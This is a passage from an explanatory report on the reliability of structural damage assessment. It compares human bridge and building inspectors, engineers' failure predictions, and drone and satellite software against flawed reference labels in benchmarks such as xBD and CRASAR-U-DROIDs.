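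On average, the inspectors gave the same part of the same bridge four or five different ratings. FHWA predicts that 68% of ratings will fall within one point of the average and 95% within two. If the average for a deck is 5 ("fair"), individual inspectors could reasonably rate it anywhere from 3 ("serious") to 7 ("good"). A model that predicted the average rating perfectly would still differ by more than one point from about a third of the inspectors, so a developer who compares software with one inspector per bridge can't expect much closer agreement.

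Inspectors also avoided both ends of the scale, rating parts in good condition lower than the researchers' reference rating and parts in poor condition higher. Many of the ratings were between 5 and 7. Overrating parts in poor condition is the greater safety concern because it makes the worst bridges look better than they are.

Many inspectors also missed basic facts about the structure of the bridge they were inspecting. On average, fewer than 25% correctly described how it was supported, and fewer than 10% noted that it was skewed (built at an angle to what it crosses). Fewer than half recognised that one bridge was fracture-critical, meaning the failure of a single steel member could bring down part or all of it. An inspector who doesn't know this has no reason to treat a crack in that member as more serious than one elsewhere.

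Inspectors did worse on the in-depth inspections, which are supposed to find defects that a routine visit can't. On one bridge, they made more than 300 examinations of welded details that contained small signs of cracking. They correctly identified the signs in 12 of those examinations, or 3.9% according to FHWA's *Techbrief* (2001), a summary of the study. All 12 identifications came from seven of the 44 inspectors who completed the task. About 40% of the inspectors gave many of the critical welds only a cursory look. On another bridge, 3 of 42 inspectors found a crack that the researchers had planted in a small weld.

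Inspectors who found small defects on one bridge tended to find them on the next, and the number of notes they took was a fairly good predictor of whether they would find them. On one of the in-depth tasks, 44% of those who had written few notes during the routine inspections reported no deficiencies, whereas everyone who had written many notes reported at least one. The inspectors with the most consistent routine ratings found, if anything, slightly fewer of the hidden defects. An agency that chose its reference inspectors by the consistency of their ratings could therefore miss the people who are best at finding defects.

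### Thirty inspectors looking for 70 cracks

Almost two decades later, researchers at Purdue University in Indiana tested only how well inspectors find fatigue cracks in steel. *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges* (Campbell, Snyder and colleagues, 2019) describes how they built a frame about 25 feet (7.6 metres) high to imitate a two-span bridge and hung short lengths of girder and other steel details from it. They grew some cracks by loading the steel repeatedly and cut others with a fine electrical wire, so they knew each crack's position and length. Most specimens had no crack. The inspectors worked from a lift that bounced as a real one does, with a deck overhead for shade and braces in the way. They all saw the specimens in the same order and promised not to discuss the test with each other.

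The first 11 participants began with a routine inspection from the ground, some with binoculars, and found an average of 4% of the cracks. They could not have found them all, because the bottom flanges hid some. They then examined unpainted weathering steel at close range and found 11% of 18 cracks. Six of them found none. Campbell and colleagues dropped both exercises after that. They had good reason not to rely on the weathering-steel result, because rust had slowly covered the cracks. On a real bridge, traffic keeps opening and closing a crack, which keeps its surface fresh.

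All 30 inspectors completed the main test, a close-range inspection of 147 painted specimens that took a little over four hours on average. They found an average of 46 of the 70 cracks, a sensitivity of 65%. The best inspector found 60 and the worst found 22.

Each inspector also reported between 14 and 268 cracks that weren't there, with an average of 90. Roughly one report in three was correct. These figures probably make the inspectors look worse than they would in practice, because Campbell and colleagues counted a "possible crack" noted for follow-up as a false call. But the researchers point out that each follow-up costs money, and inspectors who made more false calls did not find more cracks. The test has no specificity figure, because nobody can count the places where an inspector might have reported a crack and didn't.

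Inspectors found longer cracks more often, detecting 46% of those between half an inch and one inch (1.3 to 2.5 cm) long and 91% of those over five inches. The researchers fitted a curve to all 2,100 results and estimated that a crack needs to be 1 inch long for a 50% chance of detection and 5½ inches (14 cm) for a 90% chance. The inspectors differed so much that the researchers couldn't put a 95% confidence limit on the 5½-inch figure. All 30 inspectors missed a 3¼-inch crack at the edge of a weld, but 23 found the smallest crack in the test, which was half an inch long and at a rivet hole. For cracks of equal length, the chance of detection was about 16 percentage points higher at a rivet hole than at either of the other two locations.

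Experience made little difference, though more experienced inspectors tended to do slightly worse. An extra hour of inspection raised the chance of finding a given crack by about 4 percentage points. Many participants said they had rarely seen a real fatigue crack at work.

The difference between 4% and 65% does not show that inspectors improved, because the two trials were run under different conditions. FHWA's weld cracks were small, and its inspectors were looking for defects of every kind, whereas Campbell and colleagues told theirs to look for cracks and to treat every specimen as fracture-critical. An inspector's sensitivity, like a tool's, depends on the defect, the surface and the instructions. Anyone using inspectors as the reference standard for software therefore needs to know their sensitivity to the particular defect being assessed.

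### Engineers predicting when the ground will fail

Inspectors find defects largely by looking. Engineers also judge how much load a structure or its foundation can still take, and the only way to check that judgement directly is to load something until it fails.

Hynes and Vanmarcke reported an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1976 in which seven prominent geotechnical engineers predicted how much higher an embankment on soft clay could be built before the clay gave way. Each engineer also gave a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and their errors had been independent, the chance of seven misses would have been 1 in 128. Their errors probably weren't independent, since they worked from the same soil data and had learned similar methods.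 That would make seven misses more likely, but the result is still strong evidence that their ranges were too narrow.

*Insights from a shallow foundation load-settlement prediction exercise* (Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone, 2017) describes a much larger contest at Ballina in Australia. The foundation was very simple, a concrete block 1.8 metres square on soft clay. The organisers published the results of extensive drilling and soil testing and invited engineers to predict the load that would make the foundation fail. They received 50 predictions from 13 countries. Then they stacked concrete blocks on two almost identical foundations until both failed, at about 205 kilonewtons, the weight of roughly 21 tonnes.

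The predictions ranged from 130 to 2,240 kilonewtons, with an average of 404 and a median of about 331. Five of the 50 were within 20% of the measured load, and 82% were too high, which is the dangerous direction. The 11 predictions from undergraduates can't explain this result, because even if all of them were too high, so were 30 of the 39 from practising engineers and academics.

Better soil data would not have helped much. Doherty and colleagues put strength measurements from several kinds of test into a simple computer model and got failure loads between 152 and 274 kilonewtons, the best within about 1% of the measured load. They already knew the measured load, which makes it easier to choose sensible settings. Still, their results suggest that most of the error came from how people interpreted the data. Some participants, for example, left out the 30-centimetre gap between the foundation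 and the wall of the pit it stood in.

Designers allow for such errors by dividing the calculated capacity by a safety factor, often about three for a foundation. With that factor, 47 of the 50 predictions would have given a safe working load. An engineer deciding whether people may return to a damaged building often has no comparable margin, because the earthquake has reduced the building's original margin by an unknown amount.

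Predictions can also be fairly good. *Numerical prediction and back-calculation of time-dependent behaviour of Ballina test embankment* (2017) describes one specialist team's forecast, made with a detailed model, of how far a test embankment on the same clay at Ballina would sink. The forecast for three years after construction was about 20% too low. Gradual settlement is easier to get roughly right than the point of collapse.

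### The CTV building in Christchurch

The collapse of the CTV building in Christchurch, New Zealand, shows the limits of inspection. After the earthquake of 4 September 2010, inspectors gave the six-storey concrete office block green placards, and people went back to work there. An engineer engaged on the owner's behalf later examined it more closely, without the structural drawings, and found no sign of serious structural damage. On 22 February 2011, a second earthquake shook the city centre much harder and the building collapsed, killing 115 people.

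The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission, which investigated the collapse, concluded that the design had not met the building rules of its time and that the council should not have granted a permit. The weaknesses included columns and column-beam joints with too little reinforcing steel to hold together once the building swayed far enough.

A visual inspection could have found cracked concrete, a leaning storey or damage around the stairs and walls, but not how much steel was inside a joint. Someone could have learned that from the drawings, or by scanning or opening up the concrete, and an engineer with the drawings and enough time might well have recognised how brittle the building was. A rapid evaluation includes none of that work, so inspectors could correctly judge that the earthquake had hardly weakened the building and still send people back into it, even though it had been dangerous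 since it opened.

This case is a problem for software testing because a data set built from the September 2010 placards would label the CTV building "safe". A test against that data would count clearing the building as a correct answer and flagging it as a false alarm.

### Software against measurements by hand

Tests of software on single structures mostly measure only the size of visible damage. In *Seismic Damage Assessment of a Full-Scale 10-Story Building Using UAV Vision-Based Sensing*, Ji, Lozano Bravo and colleagues (2026) flew drones around a 10-storey steel-framed building at the University of California San Diego. The building stood on a shake table, a platform that reproduces recorded earthquakes. Their software lines up photographs taken before and after the shaking, evens out the brightness, subtracts one from the other and marks the pixels that changed most. In the published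 example, those pixels included a new crack beside a window on the eighth level, but also safety straps that workers had removed between flights and reflections in the glass. The researchers themselves excluded the straps and reflections.

The software measured the crack as 8.8 cm long. A three-dimensional model built from a separate set of drone photographs gave about 15 cm, and a person who examined the crack up close measured 22.2 cm. Ji and colleagues call this "reasonable agreement", but that is generous because the software's result was 60% below the hand measurement. A crack narrows towards its ends, and each pixel covered 0.85 mm, so the thinnest parts probably didn't show up in the photographs. The method worked as a way of directing someone to the right window. But the researchers chose this crack as an illustration, so we can't use it to estimate how many others the software would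 miss. The method also needs a matching photograph from before the earthquake, which few owners will have.

Korean researchers reported a much smaller error, according to a press release from Seoul National University of Science and Technology (2026). In a 120-day trial on a concrete bridge in normal use, their system's measurements of damaged area differed from conventional manual measurements by at most 4.61%. The system builds a 3D model of the bridge from the first drone inspection and aligns photographs from later inspections with it, so engineers can follow the same patch of damage over time.

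That is close enough to be useful for maintenance, but the trial covered only one bridge, and the university notes that the method works best on fairly flat surfaces. The figure also applies to the size of damage that people had already located and measured, so it isn't comparable with Purdue's 65%, the share of cracks found. Small changes are still hard to see. If one measurement were 4.61% too low and the next 4.61% too high, a patch that hadn't grown would appear to have grown by almost 10%. Errors that stay the same from one flight to the next would cancel out, so the real uncertainty about growth may be smaller.

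Many other systems sort photographs by the type of defect they show. *AI and Remote Sensing for Resilient and Sustainable Built Environments*, a review by El Joulani, Mitoulis and colleagues, cites accuracies of 95% and 86% for two models that classify defects in concrete bridges. These are scores on images taken after someone had chosen where to point the camera, which is much of an inspector's work on a bridge. Drone images of a whole bridge, by contrast, will mostly show sound concrete. The review also mentions a model that reached 99.9% on a steel frame in a laboratory but had not yet been applied to a real structure.

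General-purpose AI models did less well in an early test. In *Effectiveness of Generative AI for Post-Earthquake Damage Assessment*, Estêvão (2024) asked several of them to grade earthquake damage from photographs on the European scale (EMS-98), which runs from slight damage to destruction. Depending on the model, they correctly graded 28.6% to 64.3% of masonry buildings and 37.5% to 75% of reinforced concrete ones. Their average error ranged from half a grade to just under one grade.

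These figures are out of date. Developers have since replaced the 2024 models several times, and only a new test could show how well current ones do. The old test was probably also small, since the percentages match 4 and 9 out of 14 masonry buildings and 3 and 6 out of 8 concrete ones. With 6 correct out of 8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 97%, so even in 2024 the result could hardly have distinguished a poor model from an excellent one.

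### Measuring a crack and judging its consequence

Inspectors can tell little about a crack's danger from its length until they know where it is and what the cracked part does. The 22 cm crack on the San Diego building was longer than any in the Purdue trial, but it was in the stucco finish of an outside wall, which holds up nothing else, so it mattered far less than a short crack in a critical steel part. Campbell and colleagues give the example of a one-inch crack in a weld that joins two lengths of a girder's tension flange, the edge that the load stretches. If the bridge is fracture-critical, that crack is more serious than a three-inch one caused by sideways bending in the web of one girder among many. The shorter crack lies across the direction of pull and can quickly lead to fracture, while the longer one usually grows slowly.

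Software that reports only crack length would rank those two cracks in the wrong order. To rank them correctly, it would also need to know the type of detail, the direction of the stress and whether other members could take over the load. Drawings contain most of that information and photographs contain some of it. People do not always supply the rest. Fewer than half of FHWA's inspectors recognised a fracture-critical bridge on site.

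The same distinction affects how to score a test. Campbell and colleagues recommend that inspectors pass a practical examination, and they discuss several ways to set the pass mark. A flat requirement, such as finding 70% of all cracks, is simple but counts every missed crack equally. A requirement that rises with crack length assumes that long cracks are the dangerous ones. They consider it more reasonable to require higher detection rates for the types of crack that can break a member, and they also suggest counting false calls. These schemes could also be used to score a drone. If it were flown past the same specimens, where the crack positions are known, its results would be directly comparable with those of the 30 inspectors.

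### Inspectors who work with a tool's advice

The bridge trials tested people alone, and the drone studies tested software with people checking it afterwards. An inspector who has the tool's result before starting the inspection may behave differently from the people in those studies. The inspector may accept the result without checking it properly, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

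A tool can improve or worsen an inspection, depending on how the inspector uses it. Suppose an inspector working alone finds 65% of cracks, a tool flags 50%, and the two miss cracks independently. If the inspector searches the whole bridge and also checks every flag, the inspection finds up to 82.5% of cracks, because the inspector and the tool both miss 17.5% (35% × 50%). If the inspector checks only the places the tool flagged, the inspection finds at most 50%, less than the 65% the inspector would find without the tool.

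Over-reliance is harder to notice with a better tool. If the tool flags 80% of cracks and the inspector checks only the flags, they can find up to 80% together, compared with 65% for the inspector alone. But of the 20 cracks in every 100 that the tool misses, the inspector would have found about 13 and now finds none. If a trial reported only the average detection rate, this would look like a success, even if those 13 cracks included the most dangerous ones.

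To detect over-reliance, a trial has to include deliberately wrong advice. Researchers would randomly assign inspectors to work with or without the tool on specimens whose condition the researchers already know. On some specimens, the tool would miss a real crack or report one that isn't there. Researchers would measure how often inspectors catch each kind of error, and how much less often they do so than colleagues who never saw the advice. Asking inspectors to record an opinion before they see the tool's result would also help show how often the advice made a correct judgement wrong or a wrong one correct. The trial has to last long enough for habits to form, because an inspector who knows that researchers have planted errors will be more suspicious on the first morning than after two months in which the tool has nearly always been right.

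Agencies can also have inspectors write down their own finding before they open the tool's map outside a trial. This gives the agency a judgement that the tool has not influenced, which it will need later as a reference standard. However, inspectors then can't save time by going straight to the places the tool has flagged, and that delay may be unacceptable in the first days after an earthquake.

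### How a flawed reference distorts a tool's score

Suppose 1,000 of a town's 10,000 buildings are unsafe, and a tool has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90%. Inspectors visit every building. They recognise 70% of the unsafe ones and wrongly mark 5% of the safe ones as unsafe, and their errors are independent of the tool's. Treating the inspectors' findings as the truth gives this table.

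| | Inspector: unsafe | Inspector: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool: flagged** | 605 | 1,095 | 1,700 |
| **Tool: cleared** | 545 | 7,755 | 8,300 |
| **Total** | 1,150 | 8,850 | 10,000 |

The tool's sensitivity appears to be 605 out of 1,150, or 53%, although it actually flags 80% of the unsafe buildings. Of the 1,150 buildings the inspectors labelled unsafe, 700 are unsafe and 450 are sound. The tool correctly clears most of the 450, but each of these is counted as a miss because it disagrees with the inspectors' label.

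Even a perfect tool would appear to have a sensitivity of only 61% (700 out of 1,150), and the 300 unsafe buildings it found and the inspectors missed would count as false alarms. The distortion gets worse as unsafe buildings become rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 were unsafe, the inspectors would condemn 70 of them along with 495 sound buildings, and the perfect tool's apparent sensitivity would fall to 12%.

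Errors that the tool shares with the inspectors have the opposite effect and raise its score. A tool that reproduced the inspectors' findings exactly, including their mistakes, would score 100% on every measure and easily outscore the perfect tool, while missing 300 of the 1,000 unsafe buildings. Developers often train software on inspection records, so some shared errors are likely, and it is worth checking whether a tool that scores very high against inspectors has simply learned their mistakes.

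If we know the inspectors' error rates, and their errors are independent of the tool's, we can calculate the true figures. Inspectors condemn 5% of safe buildings and 70% of unsafe ones, so each unsafe building adds 0.65 more to the expected number condemned than a safe one does. If all 10,000 buildings were safe, inspectors would condemn 500. They condemned 1,150, so the number of unsafe buildings is 650 / 0.65, or 1,000. If all 1,700 flagged buildings were safe, inspectors would condemn 85 of them. They condemned 605, so the flagged group contains 520 / 0.65, or 800, unsafe buildings. The tool's corrected sensitivity is therefore 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.

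However, this correction is sensitive to the error rates assumed for the inspectors. If the analyst believed that inspectors condemned 2% of safe buildings instead of 5%, the same table would give about 1,397 unsafe buildings, of which the tool had flagged 840, and its sensitivity would be 60%. Changing the assumed rate by three percentage points therefore changes the tool's estimated sensitivity by 20 points. Few agencies know their inspectors' error rates anywhere near that precisely, and the Purdue results show that these rates vary widely between inspectors.

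### Repeat inspections, blind review and panels

Sending a second inspector can improve the reference, but the gain is limited because inspectors tend to miss the same difficult cracks. If two inspectors each found 65% of cracks and missed them independently, together they would find 88%. If half the cracks had a 46% chance of detection and the other half an 84% chance, again averaging 65%, they would find only about 84%. All thirty inspectors at Purdue missed the same three cracks, so no number of similar visits would have been certain to find them. Combining two lists of findings also combines their false calls. Keeping only the cracks on both lists would remove many false calls, but would cut sensitivity to about 42% in the first example and 46% in the second.

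A second visit can also be used to estimate how many cracks both inspectors missed. Suppose each finds 46 cracks, and 30 of them are the same. The second inspector found 30 of the first one's 46, or 65%, so the second inspector's 46 cracks are probably about 65% of the total, which would be near 70. Together they found 62 different cracks, which leaves about eight undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. If some cracks are hard for everyone to find, the two sets of findings overlap more than the method assumes and the estimated total is too low, so it is best treated as a minimum.

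These tests don't work if the second inspector knows what the first one wrote. A reviewer who sees a green placard, or a tool's map with the building coloured as undamaged, is likely to look less hard, so agreement is then weak evidence that the earlier result was right. In a blind review, the reviewer gets the address and the photographs but neither the earlier finding nor the tool's result. Mixing flagged and cleared buildings in the same batch also keeps the reviewer from guessing the tool's answer from the assignment.

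Panels can remove a lot of individual error. FHWA had 22 teams survey the same bridge deck for delamination, where a layer of concrete has come loose below the surface and sounds hollow when an inspector drags a chain over it. The researchers' own survey found delamination in about 19% of the deck. Only five teams came within 5 percentage points of that, although FHWA acknowledges that not letting teams mark the deck may have made their maps less accurate. When the researchers overlaid the maps, at least one team had reported delamination in 69% of the deck. Counting only areas reported by at least three teams reduced this to 40%, and requiring five teams reduced it to 21%, in roughly the right places. This combined map was much better than most of the individual ones. But the result depended heavily on the number of teams required, and the researchers knew five was a good choice only because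 they could compare the result with their own survey. A panel without such a survey would have to choose the number in advance.

A panel can't remove an error that its members share. The *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), a survey of risk analysis in geotechnical engineering, makes the same distinction for soil data, where random measurement noise tends to average out over a large volume of ground but systematic errors do not. At Ballina, the median of 50 predictions was closer to the truth than the average, but still 61% too high. FHWA's inspectors all tended towards the middle of the scale, so averaging ratings from more of them would have made the rating of a bad bridge more stable but still too favourable.

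One response is to give more weight to people who have judged their own uncertainty well in the past. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok did this in *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system* for dikes along the Dutch Rhine, where engineers often suspected that the legally required calculations overstated the probability of failure. They used Cooke's method, in which experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know. Experts then get more weight on the questions nobody can answer yet if their ranges were reasonably narrow and contained the right answer about as often as they claimed. The seven engineers of the 1976 exercise would have done badly on such a test if their other ranges were as narrow. The test questions need to resemble the real one, and such questions are hard to find for dike failures because there are so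 few failures. Finding them should be easier for post-earthquake inspection, since an agency can take buildings that engineers have already opened up and examined thoroughly, and ask each panel member to judge them from the evidence available on the first day.

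## Tests against labels drawn from aerial and satellite images

Developers rarely test damage-mapping software against inspectors' findings. Most published accuracy figures come from comparing the software's output with labels drawn from images. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) identified 11 data sets for training models on images of disasters, and the labels in all 11 came from images alone.

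### How people make the benchmarks

Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues (2019) built xBD, the largest of these data sets, from satellite images of 19 disasters. Annotators outlined the buildings on an image taken before each disaster. The team then laid the outlines over an image taken afterwards, and annotators gave each building a damage class. After a round of review, experts from the California Air National Guard, NASA and FEMA checked a random sample and found that 2–3% of the labels were wrong.

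Descriptions of xBD usually give its size as 850,736 building polygons. The counts for the damage classes add up to exactly half that, 425,368, so the larger number probably includes each building twice, once before the disaster and once after.

CRASAR-U-DROIDs does the same for drone images, in which a pixel covers 2 to 5 cm of ground, compared with 30 to 80 cm in satellite images. Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, report that 130 annotators labelled its 21,716 buildings in images from ten American disasters. BRIGHT covers 14 disasters worldwide and pairs a satellite photograph from before each event with a radar image from afterwards, because radar works through cloud and at night. It classes buildings as intact, damaged or destroyed. Cioppa and colleagues note that BRIGHT's creators suggest treating "possibly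 damaged" buildings as intact.

xBD and CRASAR-U-DROIDs both use the Joint Damage Scale, which Gupta and colleagues drew up with advice from disaster agencies so that one scale would serve for floods, fires, storms and earthquakes.

| Class | What the image reader looks for |
|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of water, burn marks, or damage to the structure or roof covering |
| Minor damage | Building partly burnt, water around it, volcanic flow nearby, missing roof elements or visible cracks |
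| Major damage | Part of a wall or roof collapsed, volcanic flow encroaching, or building surrounded by water or mud |
| Destroyed | Building scorched, completely collapsed, partly or wholly covered by water or mud, or gone |

This scale doesn't require an image reader to judge whether a building can carry its load or whether people may go in. Water around a building appears under both minor and major damage, so two careful readers could easily disagree about a flooded house. Visible cracks count as minor damage, but a crack a few centimetres wide is unlikely to show up in a pixel 30 cm across. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is "not meant as an authoritative damage assessment rating" and can't match the precision of one designed for use on site.

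### What a high score measures

A model's score on a benchmark labelled from aerial or satellite images measures how well it reproduces the decisions of image readers. Suppose a disaster leaves 1,000 buildings unsafe, but only 600 look damaged from above. Image readers label those 600 as damaged and the other 400 as undamaged. A model that flags 540 of the 600 and none of the 400 has a sensitivity of 90% on the benchmark, but its true sensitivity is 54%. Further training on the same kind of label could raise the benchmark figure to 100%, but the model would still find only 600 of the 1,000 unsafe buildings.

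The experts who spot-checked xBD's labels also worked from images. The low error rate they found is evidence that other trained readers would accept most of the labels, but it doesn't show whether the labels match the damage on the ground.

A model can even score well by judging the street instead of the building. Damage clusters, so a building's neighbours are a good guide to its condition. Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, tested nine models for this. All nine missed between a third and a half of the isolated damaged buildings, those with damage to fewer than a quarter of their neighbours. The researchers then moved images of intact buildings into damaged neighbourhoods without changing a pixel of the building itself. Outside flood events, the models now classified 73–87% of these intact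 buildings as damaged. (The researchers treated floods separately because the Joint Damage Scale makes the surroundings part of the definition.)

This fault has little effect on benchmark scores. Only 704 of the 53,850 buildings in the xBD test set are isolated damaged ones, so missing half of them lowers overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. For inspectors, these are some of the most useful buildings to flag, because they are unlikely to look for damage in a street that seems fine. Guo and colleagues also built an add-on that gives more weight to the building itself. It cut errors by 8–18% on buildings that differ from their neighbours, so most of these errors remain.

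### The same buildings from a drone and a satellite

Image-derived labels that record a building's true state should not depend much on which camera took the picture. Manzini and colleagues tested this on 15,814 buildings hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. They took the drone labels from CRASAR-U-DROIDs and had 83 annotators label satellite images of the same buildings on the same scale. Neither the annotators nor the reviewers saw the drone images or labels while they worked. The satellite images were taken between five days before and two days after the drone flights, and the researchers left out one area where the floodwater had changed between the two sets of images.

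The drone and satellite labels disagreed for at least 29.02% of the buildings, or about 4,590. This is a minimum because many buildings appeared in several satellite images, and the researchers chose a view whose label matched the drone label wherever there was one. When they used the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight, 32% of the labels disagreed.

Where the satellite labels differed from the drone labels, they mostly indicated less damage. Among buildings labelled "minor damage" from drone images, 132 were labelled "no damage" from satellite images for every 100 labelled "minor damage". Among those labelled "major damage" from drone images, 238 were given one of the two lower classes from satellite images for every 100 labelled "major damage". The satellite labels therefore matched the drone labels for at most 43% of the buildings with minor damage and 30% of those with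 major damage.

The number of destroyed buildings differed by less than 5% between the two sets. Although similar totals don't prove it, mostly the same buildings were probably labelled destroyed in both, since a missing house is obvious at either resolution.

Labels from pairs of satellite images of the same building differed only 7.4% of the time. Manzini and colleagues conclude that ordinary variation between satellite labels can't explain the gap between satellite and drone labels. They are probably right, although 7.4% likely understates that variation. Their review committee looked at all the satellite views of a building together and could change the labels, so the labels weren't independent.

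The audit has no ground labels, so it can't show which source was right. A drone image contains far more detail than a satellite image, but a house with a flooded interior can look undamaged from any height. Misread drone images also led to the demolition of repairable houses in Lake Charles, Louisiana, after Hurricane Laura, according to a National Academies report that Manzini and colleagues cite. The audit covers only hurricanes, and 90% of its buildings come from Hurricane Ian.

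Even without ground labels, the audit puts a lower limit on the error. If every building has one correct class on the scale, at least one label must be wrong wherever the two differ. The error rates of the two sets must therefore add up to at least 29%, so at least one set must mislabel 14.5% or more of the buildings. That is far above the 2–3% that experts found in xBD.

### How often reviewers change the labels

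Labels also depend on how many people check them. CRASAR-U-DROIDs has since grown to include images from satellites and crewed aircraft. *Looks Can be Deceiving* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2026) traces how 74,128 of its labels changed during review. Of the 187 annotators, 172 were high-school students. They had about seven minutes of instruction, then 45 minutes in which the organisers answered questions and corrected misunderstandings. The median time per building outline was two seconds or less. One reviewer then checked each image, and a committee made the final decision.

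| Image source | Pixel size | Labels | First labels that the committee changed | Labels that the committee changed after one review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 3 cm | 20,041 | unknown | 7% |
| Crewed aircraft | 15 cm | 20,695 | 25% | 14% |
| Satellite | 30 cm | 33,392 | 37% | 21% |

The committee disagreed with earlier readers more often as the images got coarser. Resolution may not be the only reason, because the three sources also covered different disasters and had different annotators. The first drone labels are missing because nobody saved them before the reviewers corrected them.

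Single reviewers erred mainly by leaving wrong labels unchanged. The committee accepted 77% of the changes that reviewers made to satellite labels, and it changed 20% of the satellite labels that reviewers had left alone. This is consistent with people checking less carefully once they have seen someone else's answer. xBD's 2–3% therefore calls for caution, since experts who saw the existing labels may have let doubtful ones stand.

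Annotators tended to see less damage than the committee did in aircraft images and more in satellite images, so no simple correction would fix the first labels. Part of the difference arose because the researchers kept the more severe label when the edge of an image tile cut a building in two and the halves had different labels. Manzini and colleagues also state that the committee's decision is not ground truth, so these rates measure disagreement between readers of images, not error.

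### Different tasks under one name

Two scores for "building damage assessment" may measure different tasks. Cioppa and colleagues criticise the field for this in their 2026 review. For example, if a model sorts squares of an image into "damaged" and "not damaged", an empty field counts the same as an intact house, and the model can get credit for labelling both "not damaged".

Combining everything into a single score hides more. In the competition based on xBD, finding the buildings counted for 30% of the score and grading their damage for 70%, so a model could rank higher just by outlining buildings more accurately. Cioppa and colleagues also argue that competing for one score makes models alike. In a recent contest on earthquake damage, the leading entries were so close that the organisers recognised the top four. The reviewers recommend using several scores, chosen to suit a particular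 use, and letting the map's users say which errors matter most.

In DamageTriage-Bench (2026), Xiao and colleagues try to define damage classes by what responders would do next. Its images show damage from Hurricanes Michael and Helene and the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Annotators first decide whether the damage extends below the roof into the structure, then whether it affects more than half of the building.

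| Class | Example of the response | F1 on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Lower priority for inspection | 0.91 |
| Partial roof damage | Temporary weatherproofing | 0.47 |
| Total roof damage | Urgent roof repair | 0.33 |
| Partial structural damage | Inspection by a structural engineer | 0.55 |
| Total structural collapse | Keeping people out, highest priority | 0.84 |

The macro F1, which is the average of the five F1 scores, is 0.62. It gives every class equal weight, so a model can't get a high score by recognising only undamaged buildings.

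For planning inspections, partial structural damage is probably the most important class. The model found 79% of these buildings, which, with the F1 of 0.55, implies a precision of about 43%. An engineer sent to every building the model put in this class would therefore find a different kind of damage, or none, at more than half of them. That may be acceptable when there are plenty of engineers, and it is much better than choosing addresses at random, because fewer than 4% of the test buildings are in this class.

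These classes are closer to an inspector's decision than the Joint Damage Scale, and structural engineers helped to write the rules. But the labels come from images. Annotators labelled a building habitable if the only damage they could see was to part of the roof surface, which no inspector would accept as proof that it was habitable. The outlines for Los Angeles came with data from the state fire agency's damage inspections, so someone could compare the labels for at least those buildings with what inspectors recorded.

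### Disasters outside the training data

After a new earthquake or storm, a model has to assess buildings unlike those in its training data. The standard xBD test doesn't measure how well it will do this, because all the test images come from disasters that are also in the training set, according to *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024). DamageTriage-Bench has the same limitation. Cioppa and colleagues add that xBD's documentation doesn't make clear whether the same regions appear in both the training and test sets. If they do, a model may be tested on streets next to ones it was trained on.

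Manzini and colleagues ran a harder test with drone images. They trained eight models on 17,624 buildings from six disasters and tested them on 4,092 buildings from four others. The best model, which Florida's emergency teams later used in the field, had a macro F1 of 0.554. Random guessing scored 0.175, and two of the eight models scored slightly lower.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues put the macro F1 of recent models on xBD at about 0.80. The difference doesn't isolate the effect of moving to a new disaster, because the tests use different images and numbers of classes. The drone test included a wildfire and a tornado, which made it harder because the training data had neither. But all ten disasters were in the United States, which made it easier, so the test can't show how the model would do among the concrete apartment blocks of Turkey or the masonry houses of Nepal.

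BRIGHT allows a fairer comparison between models trained with and without labelled examples from the disaster being mapped. Researchers scored the models by mean intersection over union. For each class, this score divides the area that both the map and the labels assign to the class by the area that either assigns to it, then averages the results across classes. Models with labelled examples from the disaster averaged about 50%, and models without any averaged less than 40%. Adding a few labelled examples from the new disaster raised the best model's score from 39.4% to 43.2%.

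Some of the fall occurs because roofs, building materials and street layouts vary between countries, and because a burnt house looks nothing like one that has lost its roof to the wind. Reliance on neighbouring buildings probably adds to it. Outside flood events, only 10% of the damaged buildings in xBD stand among mostly intact ones, compared with 43% in the Turkish town of İslahiye after the 2023 earthquakes. A model that had learned from xBD to judge a building by its neighbours would have been misled much more often in İslahiye.

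Microsoft's HASTE platform largely avoids the problem because it trains a new model on each image. But this requires an analyst for every disaster, and the map depends on how that person interprets the image.

### Checking one image product against another

Few people can recognise damage in a radar image by eye, so researchers who work with radar often borrow labels from maps that others have made from ordinary photographs. Macchiarulo, Giardina and colleagues (2024) did this in *Integrating post-event very high resolution SAR imagery and machine learning*, where they trained a model to tell standing buildings from collapsed ones.

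The damage labels for the city of Kahramanmaraş in Turkey came from a Copernicus map, whose analysts had examined satellite photographs by eye. For İslahiye, volunteers from the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team had marked collapsed buildings, and every other building was counted as standing. Only Les Cayes in Haiti had field records, 215 of them, but experts had assigned the damage grades remotely, using photographs and notes that mostly non-engineers had collected on site.

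If a radar model reproduces the Copernicus map of a city on a clear day, a relief agency has some reason to use the model on a cloudy day. But the comparison can't show that either map is right. Some disagreements may come only from timing, because a weakened building could have collapsed between the two sets of images. Copernicus used photographs of the Turkish earthquake zone from 7 to 12 February 2023, while the radar images of Kahramanmaraş date from 15 and 17 February.

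The researchers also removed the hardest cases, keeping only buildings marked "destroyed" or "no visible damage" from the Kahramanmaraş map and dropping those with severe damage from the Haitian field records. That makes sense for a tool meant to direct rescue teams to collapsed buildings. But in a real city the model would have to put every building in one class or the other, including those with cracked columns and leaning walls, so it would probably do worse than in the test.

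### What image labels are good for

Developers can fairly reply that they have no other data on this scale to train models on. Privacy rules and restrictions on sharing between agencies often prevent them from getting inspectors' records, and the damage grades in those records don't correspond neatly to anything visible from above. The largest comparison with ground records that Manzini and colleagues found in 2025 covered 830 buildings. xBD covers about 500 times as many, from wildfires, tsunamis, volcanic eruptions, storms and earthquakes.

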